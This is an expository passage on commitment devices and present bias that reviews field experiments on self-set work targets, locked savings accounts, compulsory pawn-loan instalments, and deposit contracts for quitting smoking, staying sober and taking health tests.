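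The standard contract paid 0.03 rupees for each field of data a worker entered accurately, plus 15 rupees for turning up. Under the alternative, workers chose a target for the day. They earned the standard rate if they reached it, but only 0.015 rupees for every field they had entered that day if they missed it. Economists call such a contract dominated because it never pays more than the standard contract for the same output, and sometimes pays less.

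Suppose a worker can enter either 4,000 or 5,000 fields in a day, and the last 1,000 take effort she values at 20 rupees. They earn her 30 rupees at the end of the week, so before work she wants to do them. By the afternoon, the effort is immediate but the pay is still days away. If her β is 0.6, she values the 30 rupees at 18 and stops at 4,000. Now suppose that morning she set a target of 5,000, and missing it would cut her pay for 4,000 fields from 120 rupees to 60. The last 1,000 fields would then add 90 rupees to her pay, which she values at 54 in the afternoon, so she keeps typing.

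In the morning she gave up the option of stopping at 4,000 on full pay and got no new option in return. She also took on the risk of losing 60 rupees if the office network fails and she can't get past 4,000. By her own reckoning that morning, the target gains her 10 rupees on a day when nothing goes wrong, so it is worth setting only if the chance of such a failure is below one in seven. A worker with no present bias would do the 5,000 fields anyway, so the target would add the risk without any benefit.

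Workers who had the option set a target 36% of the time. Sixteen percent of them never set one, while the quarter who set targets most often did so at least 60% of the time. The office chose at random each day who had the option, and having it raised average output by 120 fields, or 2%. Since workers used it only some of the time, Kaur and colleagues estimate that setting a target raised output by about 6%. They later varied the piece rate and found that a 33% rise increased output by 11%, so setting a target had roughly the same effect as an 18% pay rise. In the β model, this implies that the workers who set targets had an average β of about 0.85 or lower.

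Confusion probably doesn't explain why workers set targets. They averaged 93% on a quiz about the contracts, and better-educated workers set targets more often. A desire to impress the employer is also a weak explanation, because the employer could see everyone's output directly and had told workers that the job was temporary and came without a reference.

### Effort near payday

Changes in the workers' ordinary effort as payday approached provide a separate measure of present bias. Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned them to weekly paydays on Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday, which separates the effect of payday from other effects, such as that of the approaching weekend. Output was 8% higher at the end of a worker's pay week than at the beginning, and attendance rose too.

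An exponential discounter would also work a little harder as payday approached, but an increase this large would require a discount rate of about 4% a day, which compounds to a factor of more than a million over a year. The β model doesn't fit well either, because it predicts a jump on payday itself, when the reward is immediate, whereas output climbed gradually through the week. A hyperbola like the one that fits the pigeons' choices does better, because the value of the wages rises faster and faster as they get closer.

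If present bias explains both the payday effect and the demand for targets, the same workers should show both. Workers whose output rose more than average on paydays were indeed 14 percentage points more likely to set a target. Having the option to set one raised these workers' output by about 9% and had no measurable effect on the other workers. The option also raised these workers' earnings less on paydays, when they needed less help. Choices between sums of money at different dates, the usual laboratory measure of present bias, predicted much less well who would set a target.

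The two groups were about equally likely to set targets at first. After two months, the gap was 21 percentage points, mostly because workers who had little use for targets stopped setting them. The workers may have come to understand their own present bias, or they may have just repeated whatever had paid well, which is Laibson's worry about inferring sophistication from people's choices.

### Targets that are too easy

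Most targets were very low. The average, excluding days when workers set none, was around 2,700 fields, about half of average daily output. Kaur and colleagues estimate that workers would have missed their targets only 9.1% of the time under the standard contract. With the penalty in force, they missed 2.6%.

In the example above, a target of 4,000 would not change output, because the worker was going to reach 4,000 anyway. The 6% increase in output from targets like these, over 300 fields a day, is therefore puzzling. If the whole increase had come from the 9.1% of days on which workers would otherwise have fallen short, output on those days would have had to rise by about 3,500 fields a day, more than the average target. Most of the gain must have come on days when the worker would have met the target without it.

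Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers hurried to reach even a modest target in case something went wrong later, then carried on because they still earned the full rate for further fields. But output hardly changed on days when the office imposed its easiest target, usually 3,000 fields. That counts against the explanation, although the estimate is imprecise and the workers who chose targets may have been those whom targets helped most. Kaur and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people like hitting targets they have set themselves. In that case the contract worked partly as a soft commitment, and the penalty mattered less than it seems to.

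Workers had a good reason to aim low, and their targets may have been about right for them even if they looked too weak to an employer. Missing a target cost them almost half a day's earnings, and a slow network or a missed bus could be the cause. The harder targets that the office imposed, usually 4,000 and 5,000 fields, raised output by 213 and 334 fields on average, more than letting workers choose did. But workers missed these targets 11% and 14% of the time, and their earnings did not rise significantly.

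Partial naivety can also make a target too weak. If the worker in the example believes her β will be 0.7 when it is really 0.6, she expects to value the last 30 rupees at 21 that afternoon, just enough to cover the effort. She therefore sees no need for a target of 5,000 and sets a safe one or none. Unlike someone who signs a contract with too small a fine and then pays it, she never pays a penalty, so she gets no obvious sign that the target was useless.

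Low targets also made the contract cheap. The Mysore workers earned about 172 rupees a day and lost nearly half of that on the 2.6% of occasions when they missed their target. The average loss was roughly 2 rupees per target set, or a little over 1% of a day's pay, and they paid no fee. The take-up rate of 36% is therefore compatible with the laboratory finding that few people will pay several dollars for commitment.

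The workers also responded to the price of setting a target, choosing lower ones when they were assigned to one of the office computers that suffered badly when the network slowed down. Overall, they were no keener to bind themselves the evening before than on the morning itself, although theory predicts they should be, because the work is further away. When Kaur and colleagues looked into this afterwards, they found that workers with a reliable computer were 6.6 percentage points more likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning. Those with an unreliable one were slightly more likely to set a target in the morning, once they had seen how the network was running.

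## Locked savings accounts and fixed loan repayments

A savings account that blocks withdrawals is about the simplest commitment device. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005) describe the best-known experiment with one. In 2003 they and a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao created the SEED account (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits). Clients chose either a date, such as the month when school fees fell due, or an amount, such as the cost of a new roof, and could not withdraw anything until they reached it. They could not change this choice, though the bank would release the money for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area.

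The account paid 4% interest, the same as the bank's ordinary savings account, so clients earned nothing extra for giving up access to their money. They did not have to keep saving after the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about $2). Most clients also paid a small fee for a locked box to collect coins at home. Only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break open, so it was closer to a soft commitment.

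Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of the bank and randomly assigned about half to receive the offer. A quarter got a visit from a marketer who urged them to save but could not offer the account, and the rest got no visit. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) accepted. About 140 of them chose to lock their savings until a set date, and 62 until they had saved a set amount. An amount is the stronger restriction, because the client can only get the money back by saving more.

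Before the offer, the survey asked people whether they would prefer 200 pesos immediately or 300 in a month, then repeated the question with both payments delayed by six months. About a quarter were impatient the first time and patient the second. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account. The difference for men was only 4.6 points and not statistically significant. The questions were hypothetical, but they measured present bias separately from the decision to open an account, which makes the result for women better evidence than take-up alone.

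### Who saved more

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. The average balance beforehand was 503 pesos, so savings grew by about 81 percentage points more in the offer group. The extra 411 pesos was a little more than the typical household earned in a day.

The 411 pesos is an average over everyone assigned to the offer, most of whom never opened an account. A bank can use this average to predict the effect of offering the product, since some customers will always decline. To estimate the effect on those who accepted, Ashraf and colleagues divided the average by the share of the assigned group who opened an account, about 24%, and got 1,715 pesos per account. Some of the group never received the offer, which lowered that share. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who turned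 it down.

Even 1,715 pesos is far from typical. Half of the accounts still held only the opening 100 pesos at the end of the year. If the owners of those accounts gained only that much, the others must have gained over 3,300 pesos on average. Only six of the 62 people who had chosen a target amount had reached it.

The marketing visit may also explain some of the increase. The average gain over the group that had only the visit was not statistically significant. A few very large balances can make averages like this unreliable, but they have little effect on the share of people whose savings grew by over 20%. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher among those assigned to the offer than in the visit-only group, and this difference was significant. The account probably helped some people save, but its average effect is uncertain.

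In a follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) found that the 81% gain also faded, falling to 33% after 32 months and losing statistical significance. Only 26 of the 202 clients had used the money for their original goal. They also reported that about a quarter of clients ever made a second deposit, whereas the first paper put the share at about half.

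The bank had stopped promoting the account, and people who reached one goal may have needed a prompt to set another. They may also have found other ways to save, or decided they had saved more than they wanted to. Ashraf and colleagues doubt that people thought they had saved too much, because after a year those who had been offered the account were more likely than others to say they regretted spending money.

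A lock that expires works only as long as people keep renewing it. In the first year, 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date stayed in the programme. The owners may have valued the restriction, or they may have thought 100 pesos wasn't worth a trip to the bank.

### Savers who set their own penalty

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an account that did require people to keep saving. She worked with another bank on Mindanao and 913 people from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. A marketer helped them plan how to save for a large expense, with a goal, a date and a schedule of instalments, and offered them an ordinary account containing 100 pesos.

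Half of the participants could then make their schedule binding. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank would close the account, return their savings and give a penalty to charity. They chose the penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. A quarter of the participants could instead open an account with the same restrictions as SEED, and the rest got no further offer.

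| | Binding instalments | Withdrawal lock |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Extra savings, averaged over the whole group | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Extra savings per account opened | 1,392 pesos | 303 pesos |
| Failed to follow through | 55% defaulted | 79% never made a second deposit |

The withdrawal lock raised savings by about 33 pesos a month, almost the same as the SEED result of 34. Binding instalments raised them by nearly three times as much. People in both groups were more likely than the control group to have bought what they were saving for, but those offered only the lock were also 12 percentage points more likely to have borrowed to buy it.

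The average for binding instalments combines two different outcomes. Fifty-one savers completed their plans, and two thirds of them did the paperwork to reserve a place in a second round. The other 63 defaulted, and most of them lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters had made no payments after the opening deposit, so they paid the penalty without having built up any savings.

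In a later survey, participants reported emergencies such as illness or flood damage at a rate of about 3% a week. If these had caused the defaults, there would have been fewer defaults, spread over the whole period. John concludes that many people had chosen the wrong contract. A persuasive marketer might also have led people to sign up and then drop out early, but they had a week to reconsider before paying the opening deposit, and 45 of the 159 who signed backed out at that stage.

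### Why the penalty is too small

Eighty percent of the savers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. A larger one would have been more likely to keep them saving, but they would also have had to pay it if they lost their income and couldn't save. In John's model, a sensible person therefore picks the smallest penalty that will work, but if they underestimate their present bias even slightly, the penalty they pick will be too small to keep them saving.

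Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos a month and wants something that costs 1,800 pesos and is worth 1,900 to her. To buy it next month, she has to save 800 this month. Each month she has a one-in-four chance of losing her income, in which case she can't buy it.

If she is paid this month and saves the 800 pesos, there is a 3/4 chance that she is paid again next month and buys the item, which leaves her 900 pesos better off that month than if she had only her wages to spend. There is a 1/4 chance that she isn't paid but has the 800 in savings. The expected benefit next month is therefore 0.75 × 900 + 0.25 × 800 = 875 pesos.

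Suppose her β is 0.6. When the time comes to save, she values the 875 pesos at 525, which is 275 less than the 800 she has to give up, so she will save only if the penalty is at least 275. But if she believes her β will be 0.8, she expects to value the benefit at 700 and thinks a penalty of 100 will be enough. She therefore signs up with a penalty of 100, but then spends the 800 and pays the penalty.

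A woman with the same β who knows it is 0.6 would not sign. She knows she needs a penalty of 275 pesos, and she has a one-in-four chance of losing this month's income and having to pay it, which costs her about 69 pesos on average. The contract gains her 100 pesos if she is paid in both months, which has a probability of 9/16, so the gain averages only 56 pesos. The first woman makes the same comparison with a penalty of 100 pesos, which she expects to cost her 25 pesos on average, and decides the contract is worth having.

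In John's model, among people with the same present bias (β) who know they can't save unaided, those who underestimate their bias are more likely to sign up for a commitment device. This complicates O'Donoghue and Rabin's view that demand for fewer future options is evidence of sophistication, meaning awareness of one's own present bias.

To test this, John measured how aware people were of their present bias. She asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among participants who were present-biased in choices about money, those who reported more temptation were less likely to accept binding instalments, but chose higher penalties if they did accept. Both results fit the model, but only about one in six participants was present-biased by this measure, so the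 result on penalties probably comes from around twenty people.

Raising the minimum penalty would help some savers and hurt others. A minimum of 300 pesos would make the first woman in the example save if she accepted it, but it might discourage her from signing. A minimum of 200 pesos would still be too small to make her save, and it would double what she loses.

### How strict a lock people will use

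A stricter account may protect savings better but attract less money. In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) tested this with pupils aged about 12 to 14 in Ugandan primary schools. They randomly assigned 39 schools to a strict savings programme, 39 to a looser one and 58 to a control group. In both programmes, pupils put money in a locked box at school and could not take it out until the end of the term. The accounts paid no interest while prices rose by about 10% a year, so the savings lost value.

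At the end of the term, each school had a small market for school supplies. Pupils in the strict programme received their savings as a voucher that they had to spend there, while those in the looser programme received cash to spend on anything. Pupils deposited significantly more in the cash programme. In schools that had also held a workshop for parents, the cash programme increased spending on school supplies and raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. The voucher programme had no such benefit.

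Staff also visited the schools every week to encourage saving, so the gains over the control schools may not be due to the lock. The comparison between cash and vouchers is more informative about the restriction, because both programmes had these visits.

Research in the United States seems to show the opposite. Karlan and Linden report that Beshears and colleagues (2020) found that accounts with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted more deposits than accounts with milder penalties. But a penalty only affects people who withdraw early, whereas a voucher restricts everyone who saves, including a pupil who keeps to the plan and then finds that she already has enough exercise books. People may well accept a very strict rule about when they can have their money and still dislike a much milder one about how they can spend it.

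### Keeping money from other people

Even savers without present bias may want a lock, because it can help them turn down requests for money. A woman who can withdraw her savings at any time may find it hard to refuse a brother who needs a loan or a husband who wants to spend the money. If she can't withdraw it, she has a good excuse. Like Schelling's house buyer, she can gain from having fewer options even if her preferences never change.

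The SEED results partly support this explanation. Ashraf and colleagues found that the offer gave married women more say in household decisions, mainly those who had less say to begin with. These women's households also bought more sewing machines, kitchen appliances and other goods that women typically used. Offers to men had no such effects. One client complained that her husband would not let her save because they needed access to the money.

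Other results fit self-control better than family pressure. Among people assigned to the offer, women who had given present-biased answers were more likely to describe themselves as disciplined savers a year later. Single women were also at least as likely as married women to open an account, but this isn't strong evidence against family pressure because most single women in the Philippines live with relatives. Only 34 people in the study lived without another adult, too few to show whether they wanted the account less.

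John's two accounts provide a better test because they differ in how well they protect money from relatives. A saver with binding instalments can get the money out by defaulting and paying the penalty, so relatives can still press for it. The withdrawal lock makes the money much harder to get out. People who faced strong financial demands from others were about 12 percentage points more likely to accept the lock, but no more likely to accept binding instalments. The 12-point difference is only weakly significant, but the pattern is consistent with some people using locks mainly to keep money from relatives.

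The evidence from Malawi is harder to interpret. Brune and colleagues (2016) offered farmers an account that received their harvest money automatically and restricted withdrawals. According to John's review, 5.5% took up the restriction, and the study found that the use of agricultural inputs increased. A locked account protects money from both the farmer's own impulses and relatives who hear that the crop has been sold, so this result is compatible with both motives. Because so few farmers took up the lock, it is unlikely to explain a large average effect.

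In another experiment that Karlan and Linden describe, people did better with a lockbox and a zip purse than with a lockbox alone. They did better because they hid more money from their spouses, not because they spent less on temptations. A secret account without a lock might have worked just as well. Opening a locked account is therefore ambiguous evidence of present bias, even when people clearly benefit from it.

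### Compulsory instalments at a pawnshop

Strotz suspected that some people used debt to discipline themselves, but pawn loans impose very little discipline. In Mexico City, borrowers typically hand over gold jewellery and borrow 70% of its value at 7% interest a month. They have 90 days to repay, plus 15 days' grace. They can pay in any amounts they like, or renew the loan by paying the interest. If they default, they lose the jewellery and any money they have already paid.

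In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with about 4,500 borrowers at six branches of a large lender. They designed a contract with the same interest rate and term as the standard one, but with three required equal monthly payments and a late fee of 2% of any missed payment. Borrowers with the standard contract could already pay in three instalments, so the new contract only removed options.

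From September 2012, a computer randomly assigned each branch, each day, to offer only the standard contract, only the instalment contract, or a choice between them. Compulsory instalments reduced the average cost of a loan, including interest, fees and lost jewellery, by 183 pesos, or 19%. They lowered the default rate of 44% by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5%. About half of the saving came from borrowers losing less jewellery. The rest came from borrowers repaying sooner and so paying less interest, which more than covered late fees averaging 32 pesos.

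When borrowers had a choice, only 11% chose the instalment contract.

### What the people who declined would have saved

The low take-up would make sense if only the 11% who chose instalments stood to gain. Most savings experiments can't test this, because nobody who declines the account gets one. In the pawnshop experiment, some borrowers got the instalment contract whether they wanted it or not. Since the branches' offers were random, about 11% of borrowers in every group should have been people who would choose instalments if they could.

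| What the branch offered | The 11% who would choose instalments | The 89% who would decline | Average cost (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract only | standard | standard | 942.4 |
| A choice | instalments | standard | 930.5 |
| Instalment contract only | instalments | instalments | 759.4 |

In the bottom two rows, the 11% have the same contract, so the difference of 171.1 pesos must come from the other 89%. Dividing 171.1 by 0.89 gives an average saving of about 192 pesos for each borrower who would have declined. The top two rows differ only in the contract held by the 11%, which gives an average saving of about 110 pesos for each borrower who would choose instalments. This second figure has a margin of error of more than 1,000 pesos because so few people chose the contract. The experiment therefore shows that those who declined would have saved money on average, but not whether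 they would have saved more or less than those who accepted.

The method assumes that having a choice doesn't itself affect how people repay, so a borrower who would have chosen instalments does equally well when the branch imposes them. DiTraglia and colleagues think this is plausible for a pawn loan, though it might not be for something like drug rehabilitation.

The evidence on default is weaker than the evidence on cost. Compulsory instalments reduced the default rate by an estimated 4.2 percentage points among borrowers who would have declined them, but the estimate is only marginally statistically significant.

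Many people could have lost money even though the average saving was 192 pesos. Without the assumption about choice, DiTraglia and colleagues can show only that at least 28% of all borrowers saved money, which is still far more than the 11% who chose the contract. They also used survey answers to predict the contract's effect on borrowers who would have declined it. The predicted effect was harmful for only about 1% of them, but each prediction is an average for people with similar answers, so some people with a predicted gain may still have lost money.

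### Why so few borrowers wanted instalments

Borrowers put their chance of recovering their jewellery at 92% on average, and 72% said they were completely certain, but 44% of loans under the standard contract ended in default. A borrower who is sure of repaying has no reason to give up flexibility in order to avoid default. Among borrowers who would have declined the instalment contract, it saved an average of 216 pesos for those who were certain of recovering their jewellery and 46 pesos for the others.

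The small late fee gives overconfident borrowers a stronger incentive to pay on time, even though they are already sure they will repay, and paying on time makes them less likely to default. DiTraglia and colleagues point out that the lender could collect the fee only from borrowers who eventually recovered their jewellery. Borrowers who are certain they will recover it expect to owe the whole fee if they miss a payment, while those who think they may default expect that they might never have to pay it. Borrowers who expect to default also have more reason to hold back early payments, since they would lose that money too.

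The fee seems to make the commitment more useful. In another part of the experiment, borrowers promised to make the same monthly payments but owed nothing extra if they broke their word. A third of the borrowers who had the option made the promise, three times the share who chose the contract with fees. But the promises had no detectable effect on costs, whether they were voluntary or compulsory, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

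DiTraglia and colleagues are cautious about the overconfidence explanation. The difference in savings between borrowers who were certain of recovering their jewellery and those who were less certain was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). More seriously, the certain borrowers were no less likely than others to choose instalments, although overconfidence should have made them less likely to. Present bias didn't predict the choice either, but the survey's few hypothetical questions about money may not have measured it well. The instalment contract was also unfamiliar, so some borrowers may have stayed with the one they knew.

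Borrowers who save money may still not be better off, because paying early can mean going without something more urgent. Assuming that borrowers must finance early payments at the pawnshop's own rate of 7% a month lowers the average saving from 183 pesos to 107. Some borrowers would have paid on time anyway, and others will miss payments whatever the contract requires and may then owe fees. DiTraglia and colleagues therefore say their results suggest, but do not prove, that compulsory instalments make borrowers better off overall.

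Pawnshops have little reason to offer a contract with compulsory instalments, because the instalments reduce the borrower's cost, which is the lender's profit. Borrowers who had them were more likely to come back for another loan, but DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that profit per borrower would still fall by 12% to 19%. If a lender did offer the contract as an option, few borrowers would choose it.

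### Payday borrowers who wanted a restriction

According to DiTraglia and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues (2022) found nearly the reverse among payday loan borrowers in the United States. These borrowers were willing to pay for an incentive to avoid borrowing again, but it was less effective than they expected. They predicted their own behaviour fairly accurately, underestimating how often they would borrow again by only 4 percentage points, whereas the pawnshop borrowers were far too optimistic about recovering their jewellery.

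Default was also much rarer on the payday loans, at only 3%, so any restriction could prevent few defaults. Pawnshop borrowers defaulted nearly half the time and lost jewellery that most of them valued at more than the appraised price. A restriction on repayment could save them a lot of money, but few expected to need one.

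## Contracts to stop smoking, stay sober or take a health test

In a deposit contract, a person hands over money and gets it back only if they keep a promise about their own behaviour, so at best they break even financially.

How well a deposit works depends on when the refund arrives as well as on its size. Suppose a man rates the effort and worry of a clinic visit at 8 and its later health benefits at 12, and his β is 0.5. On the day, the benefits count for only 6, so he stays at home. If the clinic refunds a deposit of 3 on the spot, going is worth 6 + 3 = 9, and he goes. If the refund comes months later, β halves it too, so going is worth only 7.5. He stays at home and loses the deposit. An immediate refund has to be at least 2 to get him to the clinic, and a late one at least 4.

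### A deposit on not smoking

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a deposit contract to help smokers quit. Marketers from a bank on Mindanao approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account called CARES. The account required an opening deposit of at least 50 pesos (about $1), and the marketers encouraged smokers to add what they would normally spend on cigarettes each week. It paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back. If they failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

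Eighty-three people (11%) signed. They were keener to quit than those who declined, and 74% of them expected to stop within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. By the end, the average account held about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. That is less than six weeks of cigarette spending at the roughly 99 pesos a week the signers had reported, although Giné and colleagues equate it with six months' worth.

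At six months, smokers who had received the offer were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The range reflects different assumptions about people who didn't take the test. The test was easy to prepare for, because the bank arranged it up to four weeks ahead and a smoker could pass by stopping for a few days. Clients also had a reason to prepare, since their money depended on the result.

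The bank therefore tested people again at twelve months, with only a day or two's notice. By then the deposits had gone back to their owners or to charity, and everyone received the same 30 pesos for taking part. Only about 9% to 15% of smokers passed, and the difference in pass rates was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. The contract seems to have had some effect even after the money was no longer at stake, though the lower estimates are only just statistically significant.

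### Receiving the offer and signing the contract

These figures are averages over everyone who received the offer, almost nine in ten of whom declined it. As with the SEED savings account, dividing them by the take-up rate gives an estimate for those who signed. Giné and colleagues' lowest estimate for signers at twelve months is 31 percentage points. J-PAL, a research network that summarised the trial, gives a range of 30% to 65% for six months.

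The twelve-month estimate is too large to be the effect on signers alone. An increase of 3.5 percentage points among 781 people is about 27 extra non-smokers, but only 21 of the 83 signers passed the later test, and some of them would probably have quit anyway. Either the offer also helped people who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or chance inflated the estimate. If people who missed the test were still smoking, the contract can't have raised the signers' success rate by more than 25 points. The trial's estimated cost of $700 per person who quit is therefore probably too low, because it relies on the 31-point figure.

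At six months, 29 signers passed the test and 54 did not, so most lost their deposits. At twelve months, only 14 of the 29 passed again, and seven of the 54 passed. Three years after signing up, two successful clients told interviewers that they still didn't smoke but would have quit eventually without the contract. A third client, who worked in a smoky go-go bar, had held out for fear of losing her savings and relapsed soon after the first year.

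The bank's visits to clients may have mattered more than the deposit. Most clients could have a bank employee visit weekly to collect their savings. Of the smokers offered this service, 12% signed the contract, compared with 4% of those who weren't. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits. Karlan and Zinman disclose that Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

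### Giving up pay to stay sober

Smokers who quit got their money back, so signing the contract doesn't show that they would have paid a fee for it. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered a contract that cost people money even if they stayed sober. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who drank heavily and earned about 300 rupees a day. They took a breathalyser test at an office each evening for three weeks.

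One group received 90 rupees per visit whatever the result. A second group received 120 rupees if they were sober and 60 if they weren't. A third group tried these sobriety payments for three days, then chose between those payments and various fixed ones for the following week, and chose again a week later.

| Fixed payment they could have had | Effect of choosing sobriety payments, on a sober day | On a day they had been drinking | Share who chose sobriety payments |
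|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | gain 30 | lose 30 | about two thirds |
| 120 rupees | no change | lose 60 | about half |
| 150 rupees | lose 30 | lose 90 | about a third |

Choices in the first row are weak evidence of demand for commitment, since a man who expected to be sober most evenings would choose the sobriety payments for the money. In the second row, he could lose money by choosing them but could not gain any. In the third, he gave up at least 10% of his daily earnings for every visit, and 30% if he had been drinking. This is some of the clearest evidence that people will pay for commitment. Demand usually falls sharply when there is a price. Schilbach cites an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) in which 59% of students accepted a commitment when it was free and 9% when it cost 25 cents.

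Schilbach suggests several reasons why the drivers were different. They had been drinking for over a decade on average, which gave them plenty of time to learn about their self-control. Alcohol cost them about 90 rupees a day, so 30 rupees for a chance of drinking less seemed cheap. They had also tried the sobriety payments before choosing, and giving up money from a study may have felt like less of a loss than giving up their own wages.

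Some of the men may have wanted to please the researchers, although participants in other experiments presumably felt the same pressure and were much less willing to pay. The results also call for caution because the expensive choices rarely took effect. Schilbach's team carried out one of each man's three choices, and nine times out of ten it was the one with 90 rupees as the alternative. The men knew that any of their choices might count, but not how likely each was to count.

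Confusion is a less likely explanation, because demand rose slightly over the three weeks. At the end, Schilbach offered all three groups the same choices. Men who had received sobriety payments throughout were about 14 percentage points more likely than those on fixed pay to choose sobriety payments over 150 rupees.

The payments raised the share of men who arrived sober from 39% to about 52%. The men had about one drink fewer before the visit, but only 0.3 fewer over the whole day, from an average of nearly six, and that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the men who responded had put off drinking until after the test. The contract paid for a zero reading in the evening, so it gave them no reason to stay sober afterwards.

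Even so, sobriety payments raised the men's average daily savings from about 20 rupees to 32. The men could put up to 200 rupees a day in a box at the office and receive a bonus of 10% or 20% at the end of the study. Schilbach calculates that lower spending on alcohol and slightly higher earnings explain less than 3 of the extra 12 rupees, and concludes that sober men made more patient decisions. Preventing withdrawals until the end of the study also raised savings, but apparently not for men who were already getting sobriety payments. That would make sense if sobriety and blocked withdrawals solve the same problem, but the statistical evidence that their effects overlap is weak.

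The drivers who could choose their payments were as likely to arrive sober as those who had no choice, even though about a third of them had declined the sobriety payments. This suggests that the drivers who accepted were the ones who would respond. In the Mexico City pawnshop experiment, by contrast, borrowers who would have declined compulsory instalments made large savings. Schilbach's estimates are too imprecise to settle whether the drivers who declined would also have responded.

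### A deposit or an appointment

In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2024), Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues compared a deposit contract with an ordinary appointment. In 2019 they recruited 1,232 men at bars and nightclubs in Zomba, Malawi, a city where about 13% of people have HIV. Eleven local clinics offered free HIV tests without an appointment.

Each man was due 2,000 kwacha of phone credit (about $2.76) for taking part, plus 500 if he visited one of the clinics. Under the deposit contract, he received 1,000 immediately and the other 1,500 only if he visited a clinic. He therefore risked losing 1,000 kwacha, about half a day's income for a typical participant. Everyone said whether they wanted this contract before a random draw decided who could have it.

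About half the men wanted the deposit contract. Of those who got it, 59% never went to a clinic and lost their money. The figure was 64% among men who got the contract without the offer of an appointment.

| Offer | Increase in share taking an HIV test |
|---|---|
| Deposit contract | 8 percentage points |
| Appointment | 16 percentage points |
| Both | 18 percentage points |

In the control group, 11% of men took a test. The deposit contract increased testing substantially, but the appointment increased it twice as much, and adding a deposit to an appointment made little further difference.

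The comparison is slightly unfair to the deposit contract, which rewarded men for visiting a clinic, not for being tested. The contract brought in an extra 4% of men who left without being tested, perhaps because they feared the result. If the outcome is any clinic visit, the difference between the two offers is no longer statistically significant.

Appointments worked better even though most men didn't keep them. About 64% of those who made one never took a test, and another 17% took it on a different day. A man who missed his appointment lost no money, but Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Appointments*, an earlier version of the study, that he may have felt ashamed, which they couldn't measure.

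### What an appointment supplies

Each appointment had a date, time and place, and testing staff phoned two days beforehand with a reminder. A deposit gives a man a reason to go but doesn't help if he forgets, and the test dates suggest that the reminder mattered. Among men without appointments, testing had almost stopped about 15 days after they joined the study. Men with appointments kept coming for much longer, including many who missed the agreed day.

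The phone call can't be the whole explanation. Of the men who took a test after their reminder, 67% came on the day of the appointment. If they had only needed reminding, their visits would have been more spread out. Derksen and colleagues think that social pressure played a part, since a man who misses his appointment wastes the time of someone expecting him. Having an appointment may also have reassured men that they would be welcome in clinics that mostly serve women. Shorter waits are an unlikely explanation, because these clinics rarely had a queue.

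Appointments helped most among the men deposits are meant for, those who expect to put off a test. The offer of an appointment raised testing by nearly 20 percentage points among men who had asked for a deposit contract and not received one, more than twice its effect on the other men. The deposit contract itself raised testing by only 11 to 13 points among men who wanted it. Appointments may also appeal to men who don't expect to delay, simply because making one seems the normal way to arrange a test.

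### Doctor's visits that people paid for and didn't make

A reminder and a financial stake are not always enough. In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020) studied 1,725 people in rural Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or a high risk of it. A doctor held a weekly clinic in each village and charged 30 rupees a visit. The researchers recommended three visits in six months.

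Under a fixed contract, patients paid 135 rupees in advance. This covered three visits and a deposit of 45 rupees, of which they got back 15 at each visit. A second contract let them choose the size of the deposit, and over 80% of those who signed it chose zero. They still had money at stake because they had paid for all three visits. Some patients received a 50% discount, with or without a contract.

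| Offer | Bought the contract | Visited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | not available | 8.9% |
| Fixed deposit | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Deposit of their choice | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Half price, no contract | not available | 14.5% |
| Half price, fixed deposit | 25.7% | 13.7% across both half-price contracts |
| Half price, deposit of their choice | 38.7% | |

The discount made the contracts much more popular, but none of them had a detectable effect on visits or health. Depending on the contract, between 62% and 77% of the people who paid never saw the doctor. Near the end of the six months, researchers visited a random half of the patients at home to remind them, but this had no effect either. Unlike the phone calls in Malawi, these reminders weren't about a particular day when someone expected the patient.

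Patients offered the fixed contract at full price bought a total of 136 visits and made 47. After refunds, they had paid about 5,400 rupees, or 115 for each visit they made, when the normal fee was 30. Bai and colleagues point out that the contract could still have been worthwhile if each visit was worth more than 115 rupees to the patient. But most of those visits would probably have happened anyway, since attendance was almost the same without a contract. The extra money, which the clinic kept, therefore bought patients very little.

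Bai and colleagues attribute this to partial naivety, which was also the explanation for John's savers who chose penalties that were too small. They estimate that the average patient had a β of 0.365 but believed it was 0.795.

### Weighing the gains against the losses

In the studies of health deposits that Derksen and colleagues reviewed, an average of 65% of people lost their deposit. An increase in healthy behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that a contract benefits the people who sign it, because some may gain a lot while most lose money and gain nothing.

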